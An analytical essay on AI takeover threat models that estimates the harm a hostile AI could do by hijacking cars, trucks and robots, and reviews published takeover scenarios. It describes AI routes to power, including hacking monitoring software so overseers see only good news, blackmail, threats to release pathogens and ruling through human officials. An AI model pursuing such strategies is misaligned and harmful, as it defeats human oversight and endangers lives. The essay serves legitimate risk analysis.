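Big-city marathons are a natural experiment in road closures. In *Delays in Emergency Care and Mortality during Major U.S. Marathons*, Jena, Mann and colleagues (2017) studied Americans aged 65 and over who went into hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest in 11 cities between 2002 and 2012. Among patients admitted near the route, 28.2 per cent of those admitted on marathon days died within 30 days, compared with 24.9 per cent on other days.

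The difference is 3.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.0, so the true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. Morning ambulance trips to hospital took 4.4 minutes longer on race days. Trips were no slower in the evening, after the roads reopened, or in areas away from the route, which makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that the closures were responsible. Nearly a quarter of the patients travelled without an ambulance, and their journey times weren't recorded, according to Medical Xpress' *People suffering heart attacks near major marathons face grimmer survival odds* (2017).

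The researchers estimated that marathons cause three or four preventable deaths a year across all 11 cities. A nationwide attack would affect far more patients, since Americans have about 800,000 heart attacks and 350,000 cardiac arrests outside hospital each year, or roughly 3,200 cases a day. If the whole country had marathon-style delays for a day and every patient's risk of death rose by 3.3 percentage points, about 105 more people would die, with a confidence interval of 22 to about 190.

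Deaths from slow ambulances would roughly equal the number of Americans who die on the roads each day. If the attack stopped most traffic without causing many crashes, the road deaths it prevented could offset the deaths from slow ambulances.

Blocked roads could cause much longer delays than a marathon does; the 40 minutes in San Francisco is about nine times the average marathon delay. *The Tradeoff between Travel Time from Home to Hospital*, a study of heart-attack patients around Rome, also found that travel time strongly affected survival, even among patients treated promptly on arrival. Nobody knows whether the risk keeps rising in proportion to the delay. If the effect were ten times as large as on marathon days, about 1,000 more Americans would die per day of nationwide gridlock. Including strokes, severe injuries and difficult births might raise that to 3,000, though the multiplier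 of three is a guess.

But an attack would not gridlock the whole country, because most Americans live in suburbs, small towns and rural areas, where roads have verges and traffic is thin. New York City has about 2.5 per cent of the population, so on the same pessimistic assumptions it would have about 75 extra deaths a day. A one-day attack on several large cities might kill a few hundred people through blocked roads, which would be a local mass-casualty event in each city.

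### The British fuel protests of 2000

Britain briefly lost some of its road transport in September 2000, when farmers and truckers blockaded oil refineries to protest against fuel taxes. They blocked the refinery at Stanlow on 7 September, panic buying began across the country on 9 September, and by 12 September they had blocked six of the eight refineries (Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report*). Filling stations had no fuel for about a week. Chatterjee and Lyons, in *Travel Behaviour of Car Users During the UK Fuel Crisis*, cite a poll in which 29 per cent of people with access to a car said they had to stop using it.

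The fuel shortage disrupted health care within days. The health secretary put the National Health Service on its highest level of alert on 13 September, many hospitals cancelled non-urgent operations, and most ambulance services answered only emergency calls, as Public Finance's *Crisis for fuel-starved services* (2000) reported. Supermarkets warned that their shelves could be empty by the weekend, and the oil industry expected supply to take three weeks to match demand (The Independent).

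Even so, nobody seems to have linked a significant number of deaths to the crisis. One reason is that essential users got fuel first. At the height of the shortage, about 100 tankers were moving, and they supplied only hospitals and emergency services (The Christian Science Monitor, *Rough road ahead for Britain's prime minister*). Afterwards the authorities advised health services and fire stations to keep fuel on site, and assigned certain filling stations to key workers (Continuity Forum, *Fuel Crisis Report Final and Conclusion*).

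This comparison could understate or overstate the harm from hijacked trucks. The protesters wanted a tax cut and needed public support, so they had good reason to let hospital supplies through and to stop when opinion turned. A hostile AI might have no reason to do either. But the protesters blocked the source of nearly all the country's fuel, whereas hijacked trucks would leave the refineries working and many other trucks able to collect from them.

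### Estimates of life without trucks

Predictions for a complete halt are more alarming. Alan McKinnon, a British logistics professor, concluded that a total shutdown of road freight in the United Kingdom would lead to "economic collapse within a few days" (McKinnon (2011), in *Life without Trucks*). Commercial Motor, the trade magazine that commissioned the original study, reported that he had assumed normal shopping habits and that panic buying would make things worse. An industry source told Supply Chain Dive to expect "substantial shortages" of food in the United States in as little as three days.

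The people making these predictions mostly work for the freight industry or were funded by it, and they wanted to show how much everyone depends on trucks. They may still be right about empty shelves, since British supermarkets came close to that in 2000 even with some deliveries. But an economic collapse wouldn't necessarily cause mass deaths. Shops can run out of food in three days while homes still have some and warehouses have much more, and a healthy adult can survive for several weeks without eating.

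The National Academies' *Methodologies to Estimate the Economic Impacts of Disruptions* concludes that a freight disruption of up to a week would have minimal economic effects overall, that a much longer one could have severe effects, and that goods tend to move to other kinds of transport if these have room. The review considers ordinary disruptions, such as the loss of one route or one mode in a region, so its "minimal" should not be applied to a country without trucks. Railways couldn't replace trucks in a week, because few supermarkets can receive deliveries by rail and trucks carry more than 80 per cent of American freight, according to the American Trucking Associations' *When Trucks Stop, America Stops* (2019).

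Medical treatment could fail sooner than food supplies. More than half a million Americans depend on dialysis. Most travel to a clinic about three times a week, and without treatment they usually die within a week or two. If one in ten could not get dialysis for two weeks, about 50,000 people might die, more than die in US road crashes in a year. It seems unlikely that so many would miss treatment while neighbours, police and the army still had working vehicles. Still, dialysis patients are probably the group most exposed to a long stoppage, and their survival would depend on how well the authorities set priorities in the first few days.

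### Famine

Turchin and Denkenberger's warning about famine draws on an argument that starts from a much larger failure than the loss of vehicles. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) examines a widespread loss of electricity, caused for example by high-altitude nuclear explosions, a solar storm or a coordinated cyberattack. Most industry would stop, and farms would lose their supply of fertiliser and fuel. The paper also looks for ways to feed people in those conditions, so it does not treat mass starvation as inevitable.

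Very little of the argument applies if only vehicles fail. With the power on, fertiliser plants, irrigation pumps, flour mills and cold stores can keep working for as long as they have supplies. Pipelines, trains and ships still run. Tractors are an exception, because a country could lose part of its crop if an attack disabled one popular brand at harvest time. The remaining problem is moving food to places that don't have it, which takes surprisingly few trucks.

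An adult can live on about 0.6 kg of grain or similar staples a day. For 340 million Americans that is about 204,000 tonnes a day, or about 10,200 truckloads at 20 tonnes each. This is less than 1 per cent of the weight American trucks carry on an average day, based on the trucking association's total of ten billion tons a year. If each trip takes three days including the return, the country needs about 31,000 trucks to keep everyone alive on staples alone. It has about three million tractor units for long-haul trailers, so roughly one in a hundred would be enough. The country grows several times as much grain as this diet would require.

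To starve the United States by attacking vehicles alone, an intruder would therefore have to disable about 99 per cent of its heavy trucks for weeks. The largest maker has sold roughly four in ten new heavy trucks in recent years. If every truck it ever built stopped for good, more than fifty times the 31,000 needed to prevent starvation would remain. Many old trucks have no data link to the engine or brakes, and a mechanic can disconnect the link on others.

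The calculation leaves out water, medicine, fuel for the trucks and the last few kilometres from a depot to people's homes. Including these might multiply the number of trucks by ten, to about a tenth of the long-haul fleet. The calculation also assumes that a government can requisition trucks and ration food, which would be hard for any government in the first week of chaos. Even with enough trucks, people could go hungry because of bad organisation, and fighting over food could kill some of them. But starvation takes weeks, and organisation tends to improve in that time.

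Poorer countries are more at risk, even though an intruder could reach fewer of their vehicles. About 670 million people were undernourished in 2024, according to the United Nations. If a long interruption of exports from North America and Europe raised food prices and one in 67 of those people died as a result, the death toll would be ten million. This is the most plausible way for lost transport to become a global catastrophe. But exports would have to stay low for months, and grain travels mostly by rail, barge and ship after it leaves the local store. Exporters would also have strong reason to use their remaining trucks.

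### The harm after a day, a week and several months

The levels in the table are judgements based on the estimates above and exclude deaths in the initial crashes. The likely case is an attack on one or two makes of vehicle, with the power still on.

| Length of stoppage | Likely level of harm | Worst plausible level | What the worst case requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | Local mass-casualty event at most | Local mass-casualty event, with up to a few thousand deaths | Gridlock across most large cities at once |
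| A week | Local mass-casualty event | National disaster | Authorities fail to get patients and medicine to hospitals |
| Several months | Local mass-casualty event to national disaster | Global catastrophe | Nearly all trucks stay out of use in many countries, or power, ports and trade fail too |

After several months, most of the likely harm would be economic. A large maker might need most of a year to check 50 million cars by hand, but their owners could travel in other cars in the meantime, and freight companies would pay whatever it cost to hire working trucks. Some people would die because they had lost a job, a carer or regular treatment. Nobody has estimated how many, but tens of thousands of deaths seem possible in a country as dependent on cars as the United States.

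To cause the global catastrophe in the bottom row through trucks alone, an intruder would have to disable nearly every make in many countries and keep them disabled despite months of repairs by mechanics. If power and ports also failed, those failures would probably cause most of the deaths, and an intruder able to attack power and ports directly would have little need for the trucks.

Driverless freight could change that, because the estimate of 31,000 trucks relies on a large stock of vehicles that people can drive without a server. If a few companies carried most of a country's food in trucks without cabs, one flaw could stop much of the supply, and there might be too few old trucks and trained drivers to replace the lost deliveries.

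## Judging whether the machines could control people or replace their labour

An intruder who wants people to obey has to leave them alive. To control a town, occupiers have to be present where people live and work, know who is disobeying, and punish only those people, because nobody gains by obeying a power that will hurt them anyway. They have to keep this up for years. A hijacked car is badly suited to most of this. It can wait in a street and film whoever passes, but it can't search a room or arrest anyone, and the only force it can use is to run people over. A humanoid robot could in principle do police work until its battery ran down, though it would need much better software than today's.

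### The force ratio

Military planners usually estimate how large a force an occupation needs using the force ratio, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) collected force ratios from past operations, counting soldiers, paramilitaries and police together. He argued that the force must be proportional to the population, however few rebels there are, because most of its work is protecting and controlling ordinary people.

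The table applies some of his ratios to 340 million Americans and to the world's 8.3 billion people, assuming one machine replaces one soldier or police officer.

| Case | Force ratio | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after the switch to police-type occupation | 2.2 | 750,000 | 18 million |
| Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 1.9 million | 47 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 2.2 million | 55 million |
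| Malaya, 1952, and Northern Ireland | 20 | 6.8 million | 166 million |

The ratio for Germany is about the same as for ordinary American policing, which Quinlivan put at 2.3 sworn officers per 1,000 people. The German population had already surrendered, and the force only had to keep public order and suppress the black market. The usually quoted ratio of 20 per 1,000 comes from places with an active insurgency.

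Quinlivan counted whole forces, including people who were asleep or on leave, so a machine that worked eight hours a day would match one soldier, and 6.8 million machines would be enough for the United States. If machines could work around the clock, 2.3 million might be enough. Requiring 6.8 million to be on duty at every moment is probably too demanding. If charging and repairs limited each machine to a third of the day, the United States would then need about 20 million, and the equivalent worldwide figure would be about 500 million.

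### The critics of a fixed threshold

The ratio of 20 per 1,000 has weak support. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and said that having enough troops was necessary for success but did not guarantee it. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) points out that he had only 13 cases. The ratio still came to be taken for granted during the Iraq war, and the American counterinsurgency manual of 2006 recommended similar force levels. The military had dropped all such benchmarks from its manuals by 2014, according to Small Wars Journal.

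Later researchers had more data. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) compares seven statistical studies, one of them its own. Only one fully supported a link between success and the number of troops per inhabitant across a whole country. Two others, including Friedman (2011), found a link when they counted only the area of fighting. Friedman also found no discernible statistical support for a benchmark of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants or any other fixed level. The studies generally found that larger forces went with better results, but they differ even on who won. In a check of 36 conflicts that appear in five datasets, all five gave the same outcome for only 11.

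No one knows how many machines it would take to make a population submit, and a fleet below 20 per 1,000 people would not necessarily fail. The ratio is useful only for judging scale, which is enough here because the shortfall is so large. If the United States has 10,000 humanoid robots, a generous assumption, it has about one for every 75 needed to match the light occupation of Germany, and one for every 680 needed to reach 20 per 1,000. Worldwide, 100,000 humanoids would be one for every 1,660 needed at that ratio.

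Other robots are more numerous but can't do the job. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. It also counts 34.2 million consumer robots, about five times the 6.8 million in the American estimate, but most of those are household machines such as vacuum cleaners. (The federation's figures come from a sample of suppliers and leave out the rest of the industry.)

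Another approach is to count opponents instead of inhabitants. A Dupuy Institute study of 83 conflicts since the Second World War found that governments nearly always won when they had more than ten troops for each insurgent. At that ratio, 6.8 million machines could handle 680,000 active fighters, or one American in 500. But the United States has about 1.3 million active-duty military personnel and, at Quinlivan's ratio, some 780,000 police officers. If those two million people resisted, the same advantage would require about 20 million machines. Quinlivan's ratios probably understate what an intruder with no human allies would need, because in most of his cases the local police and army were on the occupier's side.

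An AI might want to control only part of a country. At 20 humanoids per 1,000 people, all of the world's humanoids could control about five million people, roughly the population of a large metropolitan area. A smaller force might hold a few data centres and the power stations that supply them. The Friedman result gives this idea some support, since the troop density that mattered was the density where the fighting took place. But people outside the area could cut the power lines and stop all deliveries.

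### Threats and hostages

An intruder might need fewer machines if it used them to threaten people. A government might well meet a demand if it learned that three million cars would otherwise crash at rush hour. Consumer Watchdog's higher estimate is that the crashes would kill about 3,000 people, and governments have made concessions to save far fewer.

That would be extortion, though, and hard to turn into lasting control. Once the threat became public, owners would leave their cars parked, which would make it much weaker. A threat made secretly to officials might last longer, but they could quietly ask the manufacturer to find the flaw. A nuclear threat can last for decades because the threatened country has no way to disarm the other side.

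An intruder who took over Waymo's robotaxis could hold the passengers hostage. If all 4,488 cars were carrying two people at the time, there would be about 9,000 hostages. The cars would have to keep moving to stop people getting out, and they would run out of charge within about a day. The intruder might get something specific, such as money or a release of computing power, but the crisis would be over before the intruder could use it to govern anyone.

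Frightening people more doesn't seem to reduce the number of troops needed to control them either. Quinlivan notes that India's campaign in Punjab, in which human rights groups alleged hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, still took about 115,000 personnel. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that in campaigns abroad, coercion has taken a larger force relative to the population than trying to win people over. An AI might coerce people more efficiently than the human occupiers in these cases did, but the evidence gives no reason to think that a small force is enough to rule by fear.

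### Surveillance

Hijacked machines would be more useful for watching people than for controlling them by force. Robotaxis have cameras on every side, many private cars have several, and household robots film inside homes. An AI could search all that footage at once, which no human police force could do.

An occupier with good information needs fewer enforcers because it can send them where they matter. AI could also replace many of the staff who collect and process that information. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people, or between five and six per 1,000, not counting informers and the ordinary police. Much of their work was listening, reading and filing, which AI could do. The people who made the arrests would be much harder to replace.

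An AI could watch people without hijacking vehicles. Billions of phones have cameras and microphones and go nearly everywhere their owners do. Fixed cameras already cover the streets of many cities. Cars would add a little coverage, mostly on roads, where number-plate readers and phone locations already show who is travelling.

### People who follow orders

The most serious way around the ratio is for an AI to give orders through institutions that people already obey. Police officers make arrests on warrants they see on a computer, without meeting the judge. Most employees carry out instructions without asking who originated them. If an AI wrote the warrants and instructions, or advised the officials who signed them, the country's 780,000 police officers would enforce its orders, and it would need no robots.

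A small outside force can police a country if it has local help, as in Cambodia in the early 1990s. According to Quinlivan, the United Nations sent about 20,000 troops and police to a country of 9.1 million, or 2.2 per 1,000 people. They supervised about 60,000 local police, who did most of the policing. He also reports that the UN force had no presence outside the large population centres and no plausible ability to coerce anyone by itself, so it depended on Cambodians' willingness to cooperate.

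An AI that ruled through human officials would depend on them in the same way. They would probably keep carrying out routine-looking orders for a long time, but many would refuse to take part in mass killing or in openly handing power to a machine. The AI would then need a force that could act without them, which is the best reason to think robots matter for control.

Even then, hijacked machines would add very little. An AI that already directed a government could buy robots with the government's money and station them where it wanted. Hijacking other people's machines would show that something was wrong and might turn the police and army against the AI. A seized fleet could help for a few hours, for instance by blocking the roads to a building while officials argued over whose orders to follow. Those hours could matter a great deal in a coup, but the AI would still need people to obey it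 afterwards.

### Keeping the power and chips coming

An AI that controlled people could have them do its physical work, but if it killed everyone, it would have to replace their labour. AI runs on chips and electricity, and both depend on that labour. Power stations need fuel and spare parts, and lines brought down by storms need repair, so most grids would probably fail within days or weeks without people. Solar panels and hydroelectric dams would supply power for longer, but only where the equipment connecting them to the computers still worked.

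In Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman gives one of the more detailed accounts of how an AI could get the physical labour it needs. Shulman studies the economic effects of advanced AI and was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thinks physical labour would be the scarcest input once AI had made thinking abundant. He also points out that even factory workers spend only a limited part of their time on physical movements, because much of their paid work is looking and deciding.

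That makes it easier to supply enough robots for any one plant. Shulman puts the workforce of TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, at more than 70,000. If a tenth of their work were physical, an AI would need enough robots to do the physical work of about 7,000 people. If humanoid robots were as dexterous as people, which they are not, that would take about 7 per cent of the world's humanoids on the generous count. But TSMC depends on other companies for machines, chemicals, very pure gases and power. Those companies have suppliers of their own, and a shortage anywhere along the chain could stop production.

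The world's industrial robots could do some of the work. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a stock of 5 million in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. But they rely on people to bring them material and fix them when they jam. Most humanoids are even further from replacing workers. According to TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026), many of those sold in 2025 don't do any productive work yet because research institutes and companies bought them to collect training data.

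An AI that used hijacked machines to wipe out humanity in 2026 would probably lose its own power supply soon afterwards. This gives a careful AI a strong reason not to try, but it would not deter an AI that misjudges the problem or has no interest in surviving.

### Whether a few robots could rebuild industry

Some writers on AI risk think that very few robots would be enough to replace human labour. In the boldest version, everyone is dead and the AI has one server, a roof covered in solar panels and one remotely controlled robot. The robot builds a crude second one from old car parts, those two build two more, and the four build another four. The AI relies on what people left behind until it can make new chips.

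The main objection is that modern manufacturing needs extremely fine tolerances and parts from thousands of suppliers, so the robot and the panels would wear out long before the AI could make a chip. Sceptics add that a robot assembled from scrap would be less reliable and dexterous than the one that built it, and that building it would wear out the first robot. With only one or two robots, a single accident could end the project.

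The optimists have a reasonable answer about supply chains. Companies organise production to be cheap at large scale, but an AI with no competitors could choose simpler methods that no company would pay for. For example, it could draw circuits with electron beams instead of using the most advanced optical machines. Electron beams would be far slower and need much more equipment per chip, but the optimists argue that they rely on simpler technology. They also expect power to be the smaller problem. Manufacturers design rooftop solar panels to last 25 to 30 years, many would probably work for longer, and some kinds of solar cell may be fairly easy to make.

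They have a weaker answer to the objection about wear. Suppose that the first robots each build two others before breaking down. If quality held steady, ten generations would turn one robot into 1,024. But if the robots in each generation managed only 80 per cent as many as those in the one before, the generations would grow by factors of 2, 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02, then shrink until the line died out. The fourth generation would be the largest, at about four times the size of the original group. Starting with 1,000 robots would give a peak of about 4,200, but the decline would begin at the same point.

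Whether quality would hold depends on which factories and supplies survive. A robot with access to a working machine shop and its stock of spare motors would not need to build anything from car parts. If people died but the factories stayed intact, the AI would have the industrial robots already in place and much better tools than in the story of the single robot. It would have much less to work with if a war wrecked the factories.

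The two sides also disagree about how much computing each robot would need. Some think controlling one in real time would take thousands of advanced chips, so the AI would run out of chips to salvage while it still had only a few robots. Others, including some of the optimists, expect human-level intelligence to need much less, so the chips in existing data centres would support a large workforce for years. Nobody has tested this, and it may well decide the question.

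A single robot would almost certainly fail to rebuild industry, as one defender of the idea conceded. Several thousand capable robots in an intact industrial region might succeed, but that is speculation about machines that don't exist yet. An AI able to plan the rebuilding could also see how risky it was. It would be much safer for the AI to wait until robots could run the power stations and chip plants, and companies would pay for those robots in the meantime because they were profitable.

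### Production forecasts

The shortage of robots is easing quickly. The International Federation of Robotics counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids (over 140 cm tall) sold for commercial and professional use in 2025. Its count is lower than market researchers' totals partly because it excludes smaller models and robots meant for research and entertainment. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and expected over 50,000 for the whole year (*Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, The Standard, 2026). Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026).

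Bank of America's forecast is the most useful because it runs to 2030. Finance.ua's *У світі за рік продали лише 7000 людиноподібних роботів*, a Ukrainian report, lists the forecast shipments as 90,000 humanoids in 2026, 250,000 in 2027, 500,000 in 2028, 800,000 in 2029 and 1.2 million in 2030. The 2026 figure looks high because manufacturers would have to ship about three times as many in the second half as in the first. The table shows cumulative shipments, on the assumption that after 2030 they keep growing by 50 per cent a year, the forecast's growth rate between 2029 and 2030.

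| End of year | Humanoids shipped since the start of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 840,000 | Forecast |
| 2030 | 2.8 million | Forecast |
| 2035 | 27 million | Extrapolation |
| 2040 | 207 million | Extrapolation |

On this path, the world would pass 166 million humanoids in 2040. Even if each robot lasted only five years, about 180 million would be in service at the end of that year. If a tenth of them were in the United States, the country would have reached 6.8 million in 2038. Few industries grow by half every year for 14 years, so these dates are closer to the early end of what is plausible without a major change in how robots are made.

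### Converting the car industry

Shulman describes such a change in Patel's interview, where he compares the robot industry, which makes hundreds of thousands of machines a year, with the car industry, which makes more than 60 million. He says that if car factories switched to robots and produced the same total mass, they could make a billion human-size robots a year. His arithmetic is correct if each robot weighs about 90 kg, since 60 million cars at 1,500 kg each weigh 90 million tonnes.

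At a billion robots a year, factories would produce 166 million in two months and 500 million in six. That rate is more than 800 times Bank of America's forecast for 2030.

Shulman's scenario starts after AI has automated research and can do the work of hundreds of millions of human researchers. At first, people would do the physical work. An AI would watch through a worker's phone and headset and explain each movement, so that untrained people could do skilled work. He thinks that in less than a year the robots built this way could do more physical work than people. After that, the robots and their factories could double in number within months.

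Humanoid robots are harder to make than their total mass suggests. A car is largely sheet metal, while a humanoid needs dozens of small motors and gears and a pair of hands. Shulman acknowledges that companies now make these parts only in very small runs. He compares the conversion to that of American industry in the Second World War, which took several years even though people already knew how to build the weapons. He expects an AI with excellent designs and managers to be faster. It might be, but new machine tools and mines take time to build however good the plans are, so an estimate of a few years seems easier to defend than one year.

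The scenario also needs a great many people to cooperate by converting the factories, following the instructions in their headsets and installing the robots in power stations. If an AI attacked humanity with hijacked cars before they finished, it would lose the workers it needed to build the robots that would replace them.

### What would have to change

Controlling a country the size of the United States would take between 750,000 and 20 million hijacked robots, depending on how much people resisted and how long each robot could work. The robots would also have to be able to climb stairs, get through locked doors and hold a struggling person without killing them. The number of robots could reach the lower end of that range in the early 2030s. The necessary skills are harder to forecast, and the International Federation of Robotics says that today's humanoids often still need a remote human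 operator.

The robots would also have to maintain themselves, or the AI would need people willing to maintain them. If each robot lasts five years, a force of 6.8 million needs about 1.4 million replacements a year, slightly more than Bank of America expects the world to ship in 2030. A world force of 166 million needs 33 million a year. An AI that had killed everyone would have to make these replacements, and their batteries, motors and chips, without human help. This seems likely to be the last of the three conditions to be met, unless something like Shulman's conversion takes place.

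Shared control is the remaining condition, and humanoids are already closer to it than cars are. According to the Counterpoint figures, Agibot shipped more than 43 per cent of the humanoids in the first half of 2026 and Unitree 31 per cent, so flaws in two companies' software could expose about three quarters of the new machines. Agibot's share is well over twice that of the largest American carmaker in Consumer Watchdog's report. The robot market may become less concentrated as more companies enter.

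An intruder would have to keep that control for years while the makers looked for the flaw and owners switched their robots off. Owners would still control any machines the intruder had failed to seize. If an intruder took every Agibot robot and no others, and market shares stayed as they are, owners would control more humanoids than the intruder did.

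## Finding what the machines do in takeover stories

In the best-known takeover stories, the AI hardly ever hijacks a civilian machine. People build robots for it or put it in charge of the ones they own, and it has usually gained the upper hand by the time any robot turns on anyone. So although these stories are full of robots and drones, they give little support to the claim that a seized fleet could defeat humanity.

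A reader can check this in any story by asking four questions about each machine:

1. Who owned it before, and did the AI seize control of it or did the owner hand control over?
2. Was it armed?
3. Does it act before the AI has the upper hand, during the decisive attack or afterwards?
4. Does it kill people, finish off survivors, coerce, distract or do physical work?

The last step is a deletion test. The reader removes every hijacked civilian machine from the plot and sees whether the AI still wins.

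The first question separates hijacked machines from military drones and from new robots that factories make for the AI. It also identifies a case that is easy to misread, in which a delivery company lets an AI run its trucks and the AI turns them on the public. The AI was the authorised operator, so it didn't have to break in. Its trucks could do no more harm than hijacked ones, but the AI would not need a flaw that many trucks share. If many companies used the same AI, it could command several makes of truck at once.

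### Machines that people hand over

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, comes closest to giving cars a role. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AIs that are no cleverer than people but very numerous. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. In his scenario, companies then put the copies to work throughout the economy, "perhaps operating large numbers of cars and/or robots" and perhaps military drones too.

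Karnofsky adds that the danger doesn't strictly depend on this. But his AIs do need a headquarters, meaning property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They might get one by recruiting or blackmailing people, or by deceiving the company whose servers they already use. From there they would build weapons, break into other people's equipment or develop pathogens until they could overpower everyone else.

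Karnofsky also imagines people manufacturing robots with back doors that let the AIs take control. Those robots would be hijacked civilian machines if their buyers wanted them for ordinary work. Without them, the AIs would still have the headquarters, the weapons and the human allies. His second version, in which people keep AI scarce, has no vehicles. A single AI hacks some servers, copies itself, and gets human helpers to rent more servers.

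*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes an older argument in which the AI has greater abilities and relies even less on existing machines. In Cold Takes' summary, Bostrom's AI can improve itself, hack software across the world, manipulate people, grow rich, and develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build and can defeat armies. Hijacking cars would count as hacking, but the AI fights with the new weapons.

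Carl Shulman thinks the decisive step comes before any of this. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of the 2023 interview, he argues that an AI piloting robots to shoot people must already have defeated the software that people use to monitor and correct it. That software runs on computers, so he considers hacking those computers decisive. People might not notice they had lost, because the hacked systems would keep showing them good news.

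If the AI in Shulman's account waits, people keep building robot factories and automated armies because they fear rival countries, and they install software that the AI has made vulnerable from the start. Eventually a government gives its automated army an order and the army ignores it. These machines are hijacked, but most of the important ones are military. Shulman adds that the AI might not need a formal army, since AIs would be running the robot industry anyway.

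An AI that acts sooner has fewer machines to work with, so Shulman expects it to favour methods that take a lot of knowledge and little equipment. It could steal money and hire people who don't know whom they are working for. It could develop a pathogen and threaten to release it if governments bombed its servers. It could offer technology to countries that are behind in AI, in return for server farms and workers to build robots. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec empire were local allies of the Spanish.

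By that reasoning, a seized fleet should be attractive, because an intruder needs only knowledge to take over machines that other people have built and paid for. Shulman lists "the control of robotic equipment" among the channels open to an AI, but his early plot doesn't use hijacked cars, probably because they would give an AI little leverage once their owners parked them.

### Machines that replace workers and finish off survivors

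In stories that end in human extinction, something has to keep the power on afterwards, and this is the robots' main job. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, calls an AI self-sufficient if it has the factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without any human labour (*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Asterisk).

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds its plot around this need. It assumes that superintelligence is impossible and that nobody can build microscopic self-replicating machines. An AI takes over one country with the help of human accomplices and rules through puppets. Over about a year it secretly builds a robot economy there, which must eventually rival the world's. It then attacks other countries with biological and nuclear weapons, and swarms of drones kill the survivors.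 Humanoid robots serve "as operators of human machinery", not as weapons. According to the post, an AI needs robots of its own only if it wants to outlive humanity.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a similar story, about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that made it and acquires computers through fraud, theft or blackmail. A human intermediary puts some advanced robots in a remote barn for it. Sable then causes the release of an engineered disease that kills a tenth of humanity within six months. With so many workers dead, nobody resists automation any longer, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the lost workers.

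According to *The end is nigh*, The Spectator's review of the book, the disease kills off humanity. But in the study guide's account, Sable still needs people to maintain its infrastructure when the disease appears, and it wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save. Humans go extinct later, after Sable has become far more intelligent and has built molecular machines that make human technology obsolete. Sable hijacks many computers, but the important robots come from factories.

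Robots have much the same two jobs in the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Biological weapons kill most people, drones kill the survivors, and robots run the economy. Joshua Clymer's story "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025) also relies on pathogens, along with a war between the United States and China that the AI helps bring about.

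News coverage in 2026 is similar. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, a huge cyberattack on infrastructure, and a concentration of power that brings down civilisation. An attack on infrastructure could include vehicles, but the article doesn't mention any.

### The plots that need hijacked machines

Hijacked civilian machines are essential in a few plots, most of which involve household robots. According to the LessWrong post, an AI would have to stay hidden until the final strike, kill quickly, manage without people afterwards and build up its forces fast in order to kill everyone and survive. An ordinary robot army would be hard to hide, and other countries would attack before it was ready. The post suggests that a world with a robot in every home might be an exception, because the robots would already be in place and nobody would find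 them suspicious.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, another online essay, describes several possible endings without settling on one. In one, a deadly virus spreads while drones and robots all rebel at once. In another, everyone has a robot butler that kills them. The essay also describes household machines that make armed drones, and a war between humans in which the AI supplies a weapon that kills both sides. Without hijacked machines, the butler ending would not work, but the war would be unaffected, and the virus might be too.

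The butler ending avoids most of the objections to hijacked cars. The robots are already indoors with their victims, and they could plug themselves in. The world has somewhat more than two billion households, so with one robot in each, every robot would have to kill about four people, which is conceivable. But even the billion humanoids that Morgan Stanley forecasts by 2050 would be enough for fewer than half of the world's homes. The AI would also need access to nearly every manufacturer's robots at once, unless people had already put it in charge of them.

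Shulman's patient AI is a borderline case. It doesn't need the civilian robots if there is an automated army, but if there is only a robot industry, its plot fails unless it can turn that industry against its owners. However, the industry Shulman imagines is far more powerful than anything humans control directly, and is nothing like the cars and drones people own now.

| Plot | Machines and how the AI gets them | Armed? | When they act | Main role | Without hijacked civilian machines |
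|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Weapons that it designs | Yes | Decisive attack | Overpower armies | AI still wins |
| Karnofsky's headquarters | Equipment that the AIs build, infiltrate or already operate | Partly | Decisive attack | Overpower people | AIs still win |
| Shulman's early takeover | Robots and weapons from human allies | Partly | After threats and deals | Physical work, fighting | AI still wins |
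| Shulman's late takeover | Army and industry that people build with compromised software | Army only | Decisive attack | Overpower people | AI wins only if there is an army |
| One captured country | Robots and drones made there | Drones only | During and after the attack | Physical work, finishing off survivors | AI still wins |
| A robot in every home | Household robots that it hijacks | No | Decisive attack | Kill | Plot fails |
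| *AI 2027*, darker ending | Robots and drones from new factories | Drones only | Mostly before and after the attack | Physical work, finishing off survivors | AI still wins |
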